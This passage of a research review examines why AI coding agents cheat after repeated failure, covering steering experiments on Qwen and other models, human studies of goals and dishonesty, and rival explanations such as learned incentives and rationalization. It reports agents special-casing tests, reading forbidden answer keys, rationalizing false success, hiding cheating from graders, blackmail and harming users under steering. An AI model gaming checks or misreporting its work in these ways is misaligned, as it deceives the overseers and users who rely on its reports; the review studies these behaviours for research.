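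The ranking was less clear when the researchers added directions instead. On the second astropy task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and adding the desperation direction raised it to 83%. Task badness therefore had a clear advantage over desperation only when the researchers were reducing cheating.

A difficulty direction could also give a weak result because it represents difficulty poorly. The stories may have captured how people write about hard work but missed how Qwen represents the difficulty of its own task. The test therefore shows only that these representations of difficulty matter less than task badness, not that difficulty itself matters less.

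Pushes of equal length may also have different effects, because activations vary more along some directions than others. When the researchers corrected for this in one of their Gemma experiments, the random push had to be nearly four times as long as the push along task badness to match it (0.228 versus 0.06). If the directions in Qwen differ as much, some of the ranking could reflect how far each push took the model outside its normal range.

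Steering directions can also differ in their side effects. For example, steering GPT-OSS in a random direction made it reason for longer and cheat less. A comparison of cheating rates is more reliable if it also shows that the steered models detect failures equally well, write about the same amount and solve as many problems that don't require cheating.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) gives another reason for caution, although it measured an agent's task performance, not how often it cheated. Steering towards calm at first seemed to raise the agent's score by 6.4 percentage points. Over ten repetitions the gain shrank to 2.1 points, and steering towards desperation gave a gain of 2.0. Neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. A researcher who tested only calm, with no repetitions, might have concluded that it improves performance.

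Jhaveri and colleagues describe a test by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that compared the effects of steering models along different directions. Unsteered models chose to harm the user in 0–4% of trials. Steering along a "pain" direction raised this to 25–75%, even when the harmful option offered the model nothing, while steering by the same amount towards fear had no such effect. Task difficulty cannot explain this result, because the models were not failing at a task. But the models never took the harmful option when the conversation alone raised their pain readings, so the finding may apply only to strong steering. Harming a user for no benefit is also very different from passing a test dishonestly.

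### What the mood and task components contain

The last two rows of the table come from splitting the task-badness direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ in two. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had directions for 53 emotions. The mood component $\mathbf{m}$ is the part of task badness that some mixture of those 53 directions can reproduce, and the task component $\mathbf{t}$ is everything left over:

$$\hat{\mathbf{d}} = \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{t}, \qquad \mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{t} = 0, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert^2 = 0.34, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert^2 = 0.66$$

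The mood component is most similar to the directions for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, and most opposed to those for content, calm and peaceful. Its share of 34% is far more than chance would produce, since a random direction in a 5,000-dimensional space would have only about 1% of its squared length within the span of 53 directions.

Subtracting the mood component alone reduced cheating to 33%, compared with 39% for the whole direction and 70% for the task component. It is tempting to conclude that mood does nearly all the work, but the researchers rescaled each component to full length before steering. Within the whole direction, a push of 0.25 contains only

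$$0.25 \times \sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.15$$

along the mood component and about 0.20 along the task component. Steering with the mood component alone applied the full 0.25, which is as much mood as the whole direction would supply at a dose of about 0.43. At the doses on either side of that, 0.375 and 0.5, subtracting the whole direction reduced cheating to 10% and to zero. The same amount of mood thus had a larger effect when the task component came with it, which suggests that both parts contribute.

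The larger mood push may also have had a side effect. Between those same two doses of the whole direction, Qwen increasingly failed to notice that its tests were failing. If the mood component caused this, some of the fall to 33% may have come from runs in which Qwen thought it had succeeded. Counting how often Qwen still mentioned the contradictory tests in the mood-steered runs would show whether mood steering had this effect.

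The "task" and "mood" labels are also uncertain. As Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge, the leftover "task" component contains anything that the 53 emotion directions miss. This would include any distress that no mixture of the 53 emotions can reproduce, as well as incidental differences in wording, for example if the going-badly stories used more repeated phrases. At least some of the component does concern the task, since it resembles a separately built direction for impossible tasks (a cosine similarity of 0.57, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The mood component can also include facts about the characters' situations, because the emotion directions were built from stories.

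### Does steering change what the agent believes?

Steering an agent along a direction that represents only mood might still affect its behaviour by changing its estimate of its chances of success. Jhaveri and colleagues argue otherwise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. They hold that the steering changed only the model's state, not its goals or its understanding of the situation. But it could also have made the model treat its position as more hopeless than the emails implied, which would be a change in its understanding.

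The Qwen experiment offers a partial check. At moderate doses, Qwen still recognized that the two tests contradicted each other, but its cheating rate ranged from 39% to 97%. Knowing about the contradiction did not determine whether it cheated, which is the best evidence so far for a response to failure that is separate from that knowledge.

However, the steered model also kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit, as if the next one might pass, even though it had recognized that none could. Steering may have made Qwen more optimistic about continuing without changing its stated belief. Asking the agent, in a copy of the run, for the probability that its next submission would pass would help to distinguish greater optimism from greater restraint.

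### Directions that track progress without emotional words

Two other studies built directions for how well a task is going without using emotional language. If such a direction changed cheating as much as task badness does, there would be less need to explain the cheating by distress.

*The Value Axis* used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received only +1 or −1 as feedback. The researchers took the next paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, and defined the value axis as the difference between activations before and after the point where that paragraph satisfied the rule. In Qwen3-8B, activations were higher along this axis when the model was confident in its answer to a mathematics problem, and higher for correct code than for the same code with its lines shuffled. Steering towards low value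 produced longer programs with rambling comments, and steering towards high value produced shorter ones with fewer comments.

These effects look more like changes in confidence than in mood, but the axis measures more than progress. When the researchers trained models to prefer a certain word, the reading rose on that word. The models then wrote fewer code comments if they had to use the word in variable names, though it did not affect whether the code worked. An agent's internal sense of being on the right track can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the task.

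The researchers chose emoji with no emotional associations for the maze that produced the functional welfare axis. *How's it going*, a summary by the study's first author, reports that the effects remained when the researchers swapped the rewarded and penalized emoji. The axis also tracked whether models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering a model that had never been trained on the maze produced the same kinds of effect, so the training seems to have used something already in the model.

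According to *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the penalty end of this axis aligns with negative emotion concepts and promotes words for failure and impossibility. Steering models towards that end made them less confident, but it also made them describe themselves negatively, interrupt sound reasoning with loops of self-doubt and refuse more requests. Lower confidence could be part of knowing that things are going badly, while the loops and refusals look more like a response to that knowledge. Keeping emotional words out of the training data did not separate the knowledge from the response.

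Williams reports a modest cosine similarity of 0.12 between the welfare axis and the main positive-to-negative dimension of the emotion directions. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but it accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the axis's squared length.

Two directions can also be related even when their cosine is small. The value axis that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt in Qwen3.6-27B had a cosine of 0.00 with task badness, and a "self-rating" axis from another study had a cosine of −0.06. The value axis did not separate the going-well stories from the going-badly ones (AUROC 0.46), but the self-rating axis did so fairly well (0.78). The rebuilt value axis may have been a poor copy, since it scored 0.71 on new examples from its own guessing game, while the original scored above 0.95 in the smaller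 Qwen model.

Neither axis has yet been tested for its effect on cheating, as task badness has. A fair test would use the same astropy task, subtract the signal that things are going badly, match the size of the pushes to natural variation, and check that the agent still notices failed tests. If the agent cheated less merely because it represented itself as on track, a changed estimate of progress could explain much of the task-badness result. If only the directions that overlap with negative emotion reduced cheating, the case for an affect-like response would be stronger.

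Williams suggests a different kind of evidence, which is whether a model will act to change its own state when doing so brings it no closer to its goal. People do this when they are in unpleasant states, as when someone takes a painkiller that does nothing for the injury. A signal that only estimated progress would give an agent no reason to do this. None of the three studies that Williams examines, including those on emotion directions and the welfare axis, tested for this behavior.

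## What research on people shows about frustration, pressure and cheating

People also cheat in some experiments when they fall short of a goal, and psychologists disagree about why. Some explanations involve anger or frustration, while others assume only that people have a reason to want the goal and an easy way to fake reaching it.

### Just missing a goal

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds with new letters. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they met it.

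The students then had at least 25 minutes to check their own words with a Scrabble dictionary and tick a box for each round to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. The experimenters had left the room, and the students put their unsigned workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. Students in the third group also paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and returned the rest.

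The students did not know that an extra round at the end used different letters for each person. Those letters appeared on both the workbook and the answer sheet, so the researchers could check each claim against the actual words without learning who had made it.

| | Do your best | Goal of nine | Goal of nine, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Overstated their result at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
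| Average share of missed rounds overstated | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Rounds with eight valid words, reported as nine or more | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

With the two goal groups combined, the average share of missed rounds that students overstated was 11%, compared with 3% in the do-your-best group. The reported test statistic, $t = 2.48$, gives the size of that difference in standard deviations:

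$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}} = 2.48\sqrt{\frac{1}{97} + \frac{1}{57}} \approx 0.41$$

The effect is modest, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. The difference between the unpaid goal and the do-your-best instruction had a p-value of 0.041. In a two-sided test it would have been about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence that an unpaid goal increases lying is weak. The difference between the paid and unpaid goal groups was not significant.

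In the goal groups, 22 students overstated some of their missed rounds and reported others honestly. They tended to overstate the rounds in which they had come closer to the goal, averaging 7.46 valid words in those rounds and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly.

Some overstatements may have been honest mistakes, since a student with eight valid words and one invalid word could easily miscount. But careless students should also have made the opposite mistake and denied reaching a goal they had met. The two errors were about equally common in the do-your-best group, but overstatement was clearly more common in the goal groups.

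Schweitzer and colleagues offer two reasons why near misses might lead to lying. A small lie is easier to justify to oneself than a large one. People may also feel worse after a narrow miss because they can easily imagine having succeeded, like a traveller who misses a flight by two minutes rather than two hours. Only the second reason involves anything like frustration, and the researchers did not measure emotion.

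The students were also selective about how they cheated. Only one took money for a round they admitted missing, and that student took a single dollar. The others who took unearned money first made a claim that seemed to justify it.

### Repeated goals and pressure at work

If frustration builds up, people should cheat more after a series of hard goals than after one. In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave some participants goals that stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell over several rounds, and told others to do their best. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, the 159 undergraduates cheated more under high goals, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row. Starting with a high goal increased cheating even when later goals were easier.

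Welsh and Ordóñez attribute this to depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use. This idea has since lost much of its support. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated a replication of a standard depletion experiment in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. The students may still have tired over several rounds, but they may also have grown frustrated or learned that nobody punishes a false claim.

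Dishonesty can also rise over time whatever the goal. *Managing in the new normal* reports an experiment on remote work in which the average lying score rose from 0.33 in the first session to 0.47 in the second, and the type of goal made no difference. A rise in dishonesty over repeated rounds is therefore weak evidence that the goals caused it.

Mitchell, Baer and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating Under Pressure*, first developed a measure of workplace cheating by surveying more than 1,000 people, according to Arizona State University's *Cheating under pressure*. They then ran two studies with other employees, who answered questions about the pressure on them to perform and, about a month later, reported their feelings and any cheating (University of Georgia, *Study: High-pressure expectations lead to unethical behavior*). In both studies, anger statistically accounted for at least some of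 the link between pressure and cheating, and in the second, self-serving thoughts did too.

In an interview about the study, Baer discusses Wells Fargo, where 5,300 employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Almost no one could meet the bank's sales targets, so this is one of the closest human parallels to giving an AI agent an impossible task and an easy way to cheat. The case shows that this combination can produce cheating on a large scale, but it doesn't show what the employees felt as they cheated.

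The surveys included questions about feelings, but they cannot establish that anger caused the cheating. People who anger easily may notice more pressure and also cheat more, even if neither the pressure nor the anger has any effect. Spacing the questionnaires a month apart doesn't rule that out. The employees also reported their own cheating, and those who admit to anger may be more willing to admit to cheating.

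### What theories predict after a blocked goal

According to the oldest of the main theories, frustration always leads to some form of aggression. Dollard and colleagues proposed this in *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), defining frustration as interference with goal-directed behaviour. Berkowitz revised the theory in 1989, arguing that a blocked goal creates a tendency towards aggression only to the extent that it feels unpleasant.

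Both versions predict attacks on the obstacle or a safer target, but neither specifically predicts cheating. A student who claims a ninth word is not trying to hurt anyone. In an agent, the theory would explain insults or pointless damage to files better than an undisclosed special case in the code.

Strain theory, from sociology, deals with cheating more directly. Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) concerns societies that urge everyone to succeed but give many people no legitimate way to do it. Merton sorted their responses by whether they keep the goal and whether they keep to the approved means:

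| Response | Goal | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Keeps | Keeps |
| Innovation | Keeps | Abandons |
| Ritualism | Abandons | Keeps |
| Retreatism | Abandons | Abandons |

A fifth response is rebellion, in which people replace both the goal and the means with new ones. Cheating is a form of innovation and giving up is a form of retreatism, so in this theory they are alternatives. A single "misconduct" score that combined them could hide the effect of a pressure that moved people from one to the other. In ritualism, people go through the motions. Qwen did something somewhat similar when moderate steering against task badness left it submitting honest fixes that could not pass.

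Merton explained the choice between these responses mainly by social position and upbringing. In Agnew's general strain theory (1992), emotion plays a larger role. Strain can come from missing a goal, losing something valued or being treated badly. It produces negative emotions, especially anger, which create pressure to do something about the situation. A person may turn to crime, but may also work harder, decide that the goal matters less or look for relief elsewhere.

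In the workplace surveys, anger links pressure to cheating, which fits this account. But the theory allows so many responses that it is hard to contradict. To test it usefully, researchers would have to predict which people will cheat and which will quit.

Carver and Scheier (1990) proposed that feelings depend on the speed of progress and not on the distance left to go. Their idea can be written as

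$$A \propto v - v^*$$

where $A$ is how good or bad the person feels, $v$ is how fast they are closing the gap to the goal, and $v^*$ is the speed they need or expect. Suppose two students each have 1,000 words of an essay left and must write 200 an hour to finish on time. One has been writing 400 an hour and the other 50. The first should feel good and the second frustrated, although both are equally far from the end.

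In this theory, a bad feeling makes people try harder if they still expect to succeed, and withdraw if they don't. Cheating is another way to close the gap, though it is not part of the theory.

Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and unethical behavior*, used the theory to refine the finding about near misses. Nishioka predicted that people whose progress was steady or speeding up would lie more after a narrow miss than after a wide one, and that this difference would be weak among people whose progress was slowing. Two experiments gave these predictions some support. If they are right, the effect of distance from the goal depends on recent progress, so experiments need to vary the two separately.

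Other theories concern letting go of a goal. Klinger (1975) described a typical sequence in which people first try harder as a goal slips away, then become angry, then lose heart, and finally recover as they stop caring about it. This predicts that extra effort and anger will come before quitting, and that the distress will fade once the person has let go.

Wrosch and colleagues (2003) found that people who said they could more easily give up unattainable goals and take up new ones also reported greater wellbeing. The result fits the view that giving up can be healthy, but it may be that happier people find it easier to move on.

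Some explanations of cheating don't require anger or even a bad mood. *Motivated to disengage* proposes that high goals change people's moral reasoning, so that they talk themselves out of applying a rule they would normally accept.

### Replications and retractions

Attempts to reproduce the effect of goals on cheating have had mixed results. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended an American laboratory experiment with 101 participants, who worked on a search task under do-your-best, consistently high or rising goals. Contrary to expectation, the goals had no detectable effect on cheating, but rising goals made participants see the goals as less fair and feel less committed to them.

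The sample was small, however. If a third of the participants were in the do-your-best group, comparing them with everyone else would detect an effect of 0.41 standard deviations only about half the time. A null result from such an experiment lowers confidence in the effect but does not refute it.

Chao and Larkin (2017), in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, suggest a reason experiments disagree about the effect of goals on cheating. In their experiment, goals alone produced very little cheating. Cheating rose substantially when the researchers also framed the goal as a comparison with other people or raised the pay for each unit of work. Experiments could therefore disagree because their participants had different reasons to care about the goal.

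The wider literature on dishonesty has more serious problems. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments that used coin flips, die rolls and similar tasks, and found signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty. Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods and data, argues that these experiments, despite their simple designs, differ too much to combine meaningfully. A precise average from this meta-analysis would therefore be a poor guide to how often people cheat.

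Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analyzed 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in that meta-analysis. He used a z-curve, which estimates from the pattern of significant results how many would be significant again if the studies were repeated, and how many nonsignificant results went unpublished. Bartoš estimated that exact repetitions would give a significant result in the same direction only about 38% of the time (95% interval 26% to 49%). Of the published tests, 69% were significant, but he estimated that only 8% of all the tests researchers had run were. Much of the unpublished evidence was therefore probably negative.

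These figures describe a body of work, so they cannot show that any single study is unreliable. They also come from articles that used different tasks from the word puzzle in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment has a modest sample and, in its main group comparisons, p-values not far below the significance threshold, which are the features Bartoš warns about. Its near-miss result is much stronger statistically ($p < 0.001$), although it is based on 22 people.

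A well-known finding that moral reminders reduce cheating did not replicate in a large study. In the original experiment, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a puzzle task claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who recalled books from school. Orthey, McCarthy and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, coordinated 25 replications under a protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

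Some papers in the field have also turned out to contain unreliable data. A 2012 paper claimed that signing a form at the beginning makes people more honest. The replication record kept by FORRT, a project on open and reproducible research, lists a failed attempt to reproduce it, and the journal has since retracted the paper. Francesca Gino, one of its authors, denies allegations of fabricating data in several studies. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, as Lee, Mao and Paulus report in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*.

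Gino sued the university, and in November 2026 a judge dismissed all eight of her claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). A study by Dan Ariely in which outside investigators had found signs of data tampering has also been retracted (Retraction Watch, 2026, *Weekend reads*).

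### Emotion or incentive?

Even if all the goal experiments replicated, they would not show that frustration causes cheating, because people who miss a goal may feel bad about it but also have something to gain by lying. Schweitzer and colleagues removed the money for one group, but those students could still enjoy the thought of having succeeded. Chao and Larkin's comparison with other people has the same ambiguity, because falling behind others may hurt and claiming to be ahead may be satisfying.

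*Goal Missed, Self Hit* argues that missing a performance goal threatens people's self-image because they take the failure as proof that they lack ability. Lying could then protect their self-image, and the bad feeling might be only a by-product of the threat. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) found that learning goals led to less unethical behaviour than outcome goals, without lowering performance. This fits the self-image explanation, but it also fits one based on incentives, since people with a learning goal have less to gain from faking an outcome.

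Spoelma (2022), in *Counteracting the Effects of Performance Pressure on Cheating*, tried to block the emotional effect of pressure in a laboratory experiment. Among people who had affirmed their core personal values, pressure no longer increased anger or cheating, and the path from pressure through anger to cheating disappeared. This is better evidence than a survey because the researcher intervened and both anger and cheating changed.

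But the exercise may have changed more than anger. According to the theory behind it, people who have just affirmed their values feel less need to defend themselves. They may then care less about looking successful and so have less to gain from cheating. The exercise could therefore have reduced both anger and cheating without the drop in anger causing the drop in cheating.

A cleaner experiment would leave the goal and the pay unchanged and provoke anger with something unrelated to the task, such as an insult from a stranger. Psychologists call anger provoked this way an incidental emotion. Steering is a rough equivalent for agents, because it changes an internal state without adding a failure to the transcript. Neither method fully reproduces ordinary frustration, which comes with the knowledge that honest work has failed. A person angry about an insult may behave differently from one angry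 about the task.

### A prediction for agents

Research on people suggests that closeness to success and recent progress might each affect what an agent does after failing. Researchers could test this by writing four histories for one coding task. Two histories would end with one test still failing, and the other two with six. In each pair, the number of failing tests would fall steadily over ten submissions in one history and stay the same in the other. The researchers would then have many copies of an agent continue from each history.

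All four histories would need equally neutral feedback and a message that no honest solution can pass the remaining tests. Otherwise, the agent's estimate of its chances could explain any difference. Cheating should also take the same effort in every history, for instance one forbidden command that marks all tests as passed. ImpossibleBench does not meet this condition, because its scoring makes cheating look more common near success.

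If the human near-miss effect carries over to AI agents, they should run the forbidden command more often with one failing test than with six. Carver and Scheier's theory instead predicts higher readings of a frustration-like state after progress stalls, whether one test is failing or six. If that state also affects behaviour, stalled agents should cheat or quit more often. The experiment should count cheating and quitting separately.

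If agents cheat more after a near miss but readings of the frustration-like state don't change, that would be evidence against frustration as the cause. The agents might cheat more because a small cheat is easier to justify, or because they imitate how people behave in the training text. If stalled progress raises the readings but doesn't change how much agents cheat, that would suggest that the state follows failure but doesn't cause misconduct.

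### Where the analogy breaks down

When people get angry, their hearts beat faster, their muscles tense and their attention narrows, and these changes can push them to act before thinking. A language model can represent a racing heart because people have written about racing hearts, but it has no body, so bodily arousal cannot explain why an agent acts hastily.

Agents do not tire as people do either. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, and no store of energy shrinks from one step to the next. Long transcripts can still make a model's work worse, and Claude Mythos 5's activations seemed to suggest tiredness in one long session. These effects would need an explanation other than a resource running down.

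A person's mood can outlast its cause, so an employee who comes home angry may still be angry at work the next day. An agent usually carries nothing from one run to the next unless a developer has given it a memory or notes. Within a run, the record of failures can keep evoking a similar state, but researchers can delete that record, which they can't do with a person's memory, and see whether the state disappears.

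People and agents differ most in their personal stakes. In Mitchell and colleagues' theory, employees cheat to protect themselves, because they may lose their jobs if they miss their targets. Students in the laboratory had a few dollars or their pride at stake. An agent has no salary, but its training may have rewarded it for passing tests, and a prompt can describe a threat to it, as Anthropic's blackmail scenario did. Qwen cheated in almost every run of the astropy task, which contained no such threat.

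## Competing explanations of why failure leads to misconduct

One explanation of why failure leads to misconduct is simply that passing a check usually earned the agent a reward in training. The others are that the agent is imitating people, responding to a signal that its current approach isn't working, seeking relief from an unpleasant state, or using reasoning that excuses a shortcut. Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others don't, but few experiments have tested these predictions directly.

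### Learned incentive

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still pays more on average, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle and not as evidence of what people want. Cheating pays more when

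$$(p_c - p_h)\,R > q\,L$$

Here $R$ is the reward for passing, $p_c$ is the chance that a cheat will pass, $p_h$ is the chance that honest work will pass, $q$ is the chance that the monitor catches the cheat, and $L$ is the penalty.

Suppose that passing earns 1 point, a cheat passes 90% of the time, and the monitor catches one cheat in ten and deducts 3 points, for an expected penalty of 0.3. On an easy task, where honest work passes 80% of the time, cheating gains only 0.1 before the penalty, so it isn't worth it. On a hard task, where honest work passes 5% of the time, cheating gains 0.85, which is more than the penalty. Failure leads to cheating in this example only because honest work is unlikely to pass.

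Training strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward, so an agent may learn to turn to shortcuts after honest attempts fail without calculating any of this. Baum adds that safety training may not undo the habit, because an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary task training can learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

If learned incentives fully explain the misconduct, cheating should depend on the reward for each option and the risk of detection. Changing the agent's state should make no difference unless it also changes the agent's estimate of its chances.

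Agents respond to payoffs. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a faulty test required the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model could read the script that computed its reward. It fitted its code to the faulty test more often when failing one test meant no reward than when an honest solution still earned five-sixths of it. The exact size of the partial reward made no difference, however, which looks more like a reaction to total failure than a careful calculation. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents deceived more when the prompt added incentives to do so, such as a penalty for honestly reporting that the code was unchanged.

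Several training studies also support this explanation. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning could make a model pursue a displayed payoff, such as a balance or score, in new domains and at the expense of its real task. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) cites a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, in which the model increasingly prioritized the grader's judgment over what developers or users intended.

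*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) repaired loopholes in the training tasks during reinforcement learning. The average rate of reward hacking over 160 training steps was 0.3% or less, compared with about 37% without repairs. Some of that drop is automatic, because agents can't use a loophole that no longer exists. But on new, unrepaired tasks, agents trained with repairs solved about 19% honestly, compared with 9.5% for agents trained without them.

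Developers also seem able to reduce cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Steering Qwen against task badness cut its cheating from 97% to 39%, although the task and its checks stayed the same. A warning that a human auditor would review every file change should have reduced cheating, but its effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

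In a stronger version of the explanation, training produces "reward-seeking", which OpenAI defines as representing the grader and adapting to what it seems to reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate a reward-seeking experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. A model could still learn a habit of cheating without representing a grader.

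### Imitation of desperate people

When the assistant's work keeps failing, the model may do what a human author would and write the assistant as a desperate character who cuts corners. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for this kind of behavior, which is modeled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and is driven by the model's representations of emotion concepts.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that steering shows that these representations affect behavior. But Zare argues that an emotion also coordinates attention, memory and readiness to act, and nobody has yet shown this in a model.

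If imitation is the cause, cues about the character should change how often the model cheats even when the payoffs stay the same. The link between desperation and cheating should also exist before any reinforcement learning.

The first part of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave seven models written dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human-like impulses, including stress and frustration. The shortcut answers also contained many more of the excuses that criminologists have recorded among offenders.

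That result fits the imitation explanation, but telling a model to assume stress and frustration comes close to asking it to take the shortcut. Stated choices also predicted actions poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in most of its coding runs. A shutdown threat, which often makes AIs desperate in fiction, did not increase cheating on the coding tasks.

Human text also describes many people who fail honestly, so imitation can explain almost any response to failure unless researchers specify in advance which character a model is playing.

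### A signal to change strategy

An agent that works over many steps needs to estimate how well its current approach is working. A frustration-like state could be a low estimate that prompts the agent to try another strategy, much as bad feelings guide effort in Carver and Scheier's theory. Cheating is then one of the remaining strategies.

This explanation predicts that the state will also promote new honest methods, requests for help and perhaps quitting, and that an agent with a good honest alternative should take it. Kroiz and colleagues' models bought more hints after losing a practice game, and hint purchases rose more than cheating did. Qwen also gave up on honest fixes sooner when steered towards task badness and persisted longer when steered away from it.

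Gemma 3 fits less well, because rejection made it read the forbidden answer key much more often but did not have a similar effect on quitting. Gemma may not have treated quitting as a strategy, since quitting does not help solve the puzzle.

The progress signal is also hard to separate from learned incentive, because the agent may use the signal to estimate $p_h$, the chance that honest work will pass. If so, the two explanations describe parts of one process.

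### Relief

In both Claude and Qwen, the readings fell after a cheat had passed the tests. This suggests the conjecture that if a cheat both ends the state and earns a reward, training may make the state more likely to lead to cheating.

The role of relief in this process is less obvious than it sounds. A standard reinforcement-learning update has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

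where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The fall in the reading after the cheat does not appear in this formula, so it cannot reinforce anything by itself. But the state before the cheat is part of the computation that produced the action. A rewarded cheat can therefore strengthen the link from the state to cheating, with the state acting as a cue and the relief as a by-product. Relief would matter in its own right only if the model had learned to seek it.

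Training can provide the necessary experience. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training, which went straight from "Still timeouts" to "simplest hack". These examples show how training could pair failure with cheating, but they don't show that a frustration-like state links the two.

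If the state has become a cue, its effect on cheating should grow during training, especially where exploiting loopholes after repeated failure earns reward. A model that seeks relief should also pass Williams's proposed test by taking an otherwise useless action that lowers the reading.

### Rationalization and bluffing

An agent may also cheat because it has convinced itself that the shortcut is acceptable or that it has succeeded. Experiments in 2026 on why models game tasks found both this pattern and deliberate cheating in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance, and to mark the work ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test that would have checked this was switched off.

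In one run, the model reached the target by changing the chart's output, noted that nothing would check the output, and marked the work ready. When the researchers restarted the run from just before this decision and told the model that the test was back on, it stopped cheating. Telling it that the test was still off had little or no effect.

In another run, a busy computer made the timings erratic, but all were at least 150 milliseconds. The model added up rough estimates, reached about 149 and marked the work ready because it "should be" fast enough on a stable system. Switching the test back on did not prevent this. The model marked the work ready in 73 of 96 continuations without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. An agent counting on not getting caught should have stopped, so this one seems to have believed its own excuse.

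Training can encourage motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a judge model found more of it as reinforcement learning progressed, with models justifying behavior that contradicted their written principles. Baum argues that reward can favor motivated reasoning even when the grader does not score the reasoning. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that models can also learn it by training on another model's responses, even when those responses concern choices that break no rule.

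*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the incentive came first. The model GLM-5.1 had to flag legal risks in contracts, and it did so accurately under one set of instructions. Under another, which stressed a performance target, it found that an automatic check rejected reports containing terms such as "high risk". It then found a reason to work around the check instead of reporting the conflict.

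Careless bluffing is an even simpler explanation. Some models may bluff whenever they lack an answer, in which case failure only creates more occasions for bluffing. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to invent more instructions when asked about a nonexistent command-line tool, even though that question takes one turn and involves no repeated failure.

Neither explanation covers every case. In a number-guessing game, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B read the file containing the secret number and called its own behavior cheating. In 46 of the 50 runs where it read the file, its summary for the grader described a legitimate search instead.

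The same research gives a reason not to assume that a model's stated wishes cause its behavior. On the prime-number task, DeepSeek sometimes settled on an honest solution and then wrote "Wait, I just want to pass." When the researchers had it generate something else at that point, its cheating rate fell by about 5 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included zero.

If rationalization is the main cause, removing the excuse should stop the cheating, whatever the agent's state. Bluffing should also be about as common without a history of failure as with one.

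### Copying a teammate's cheat

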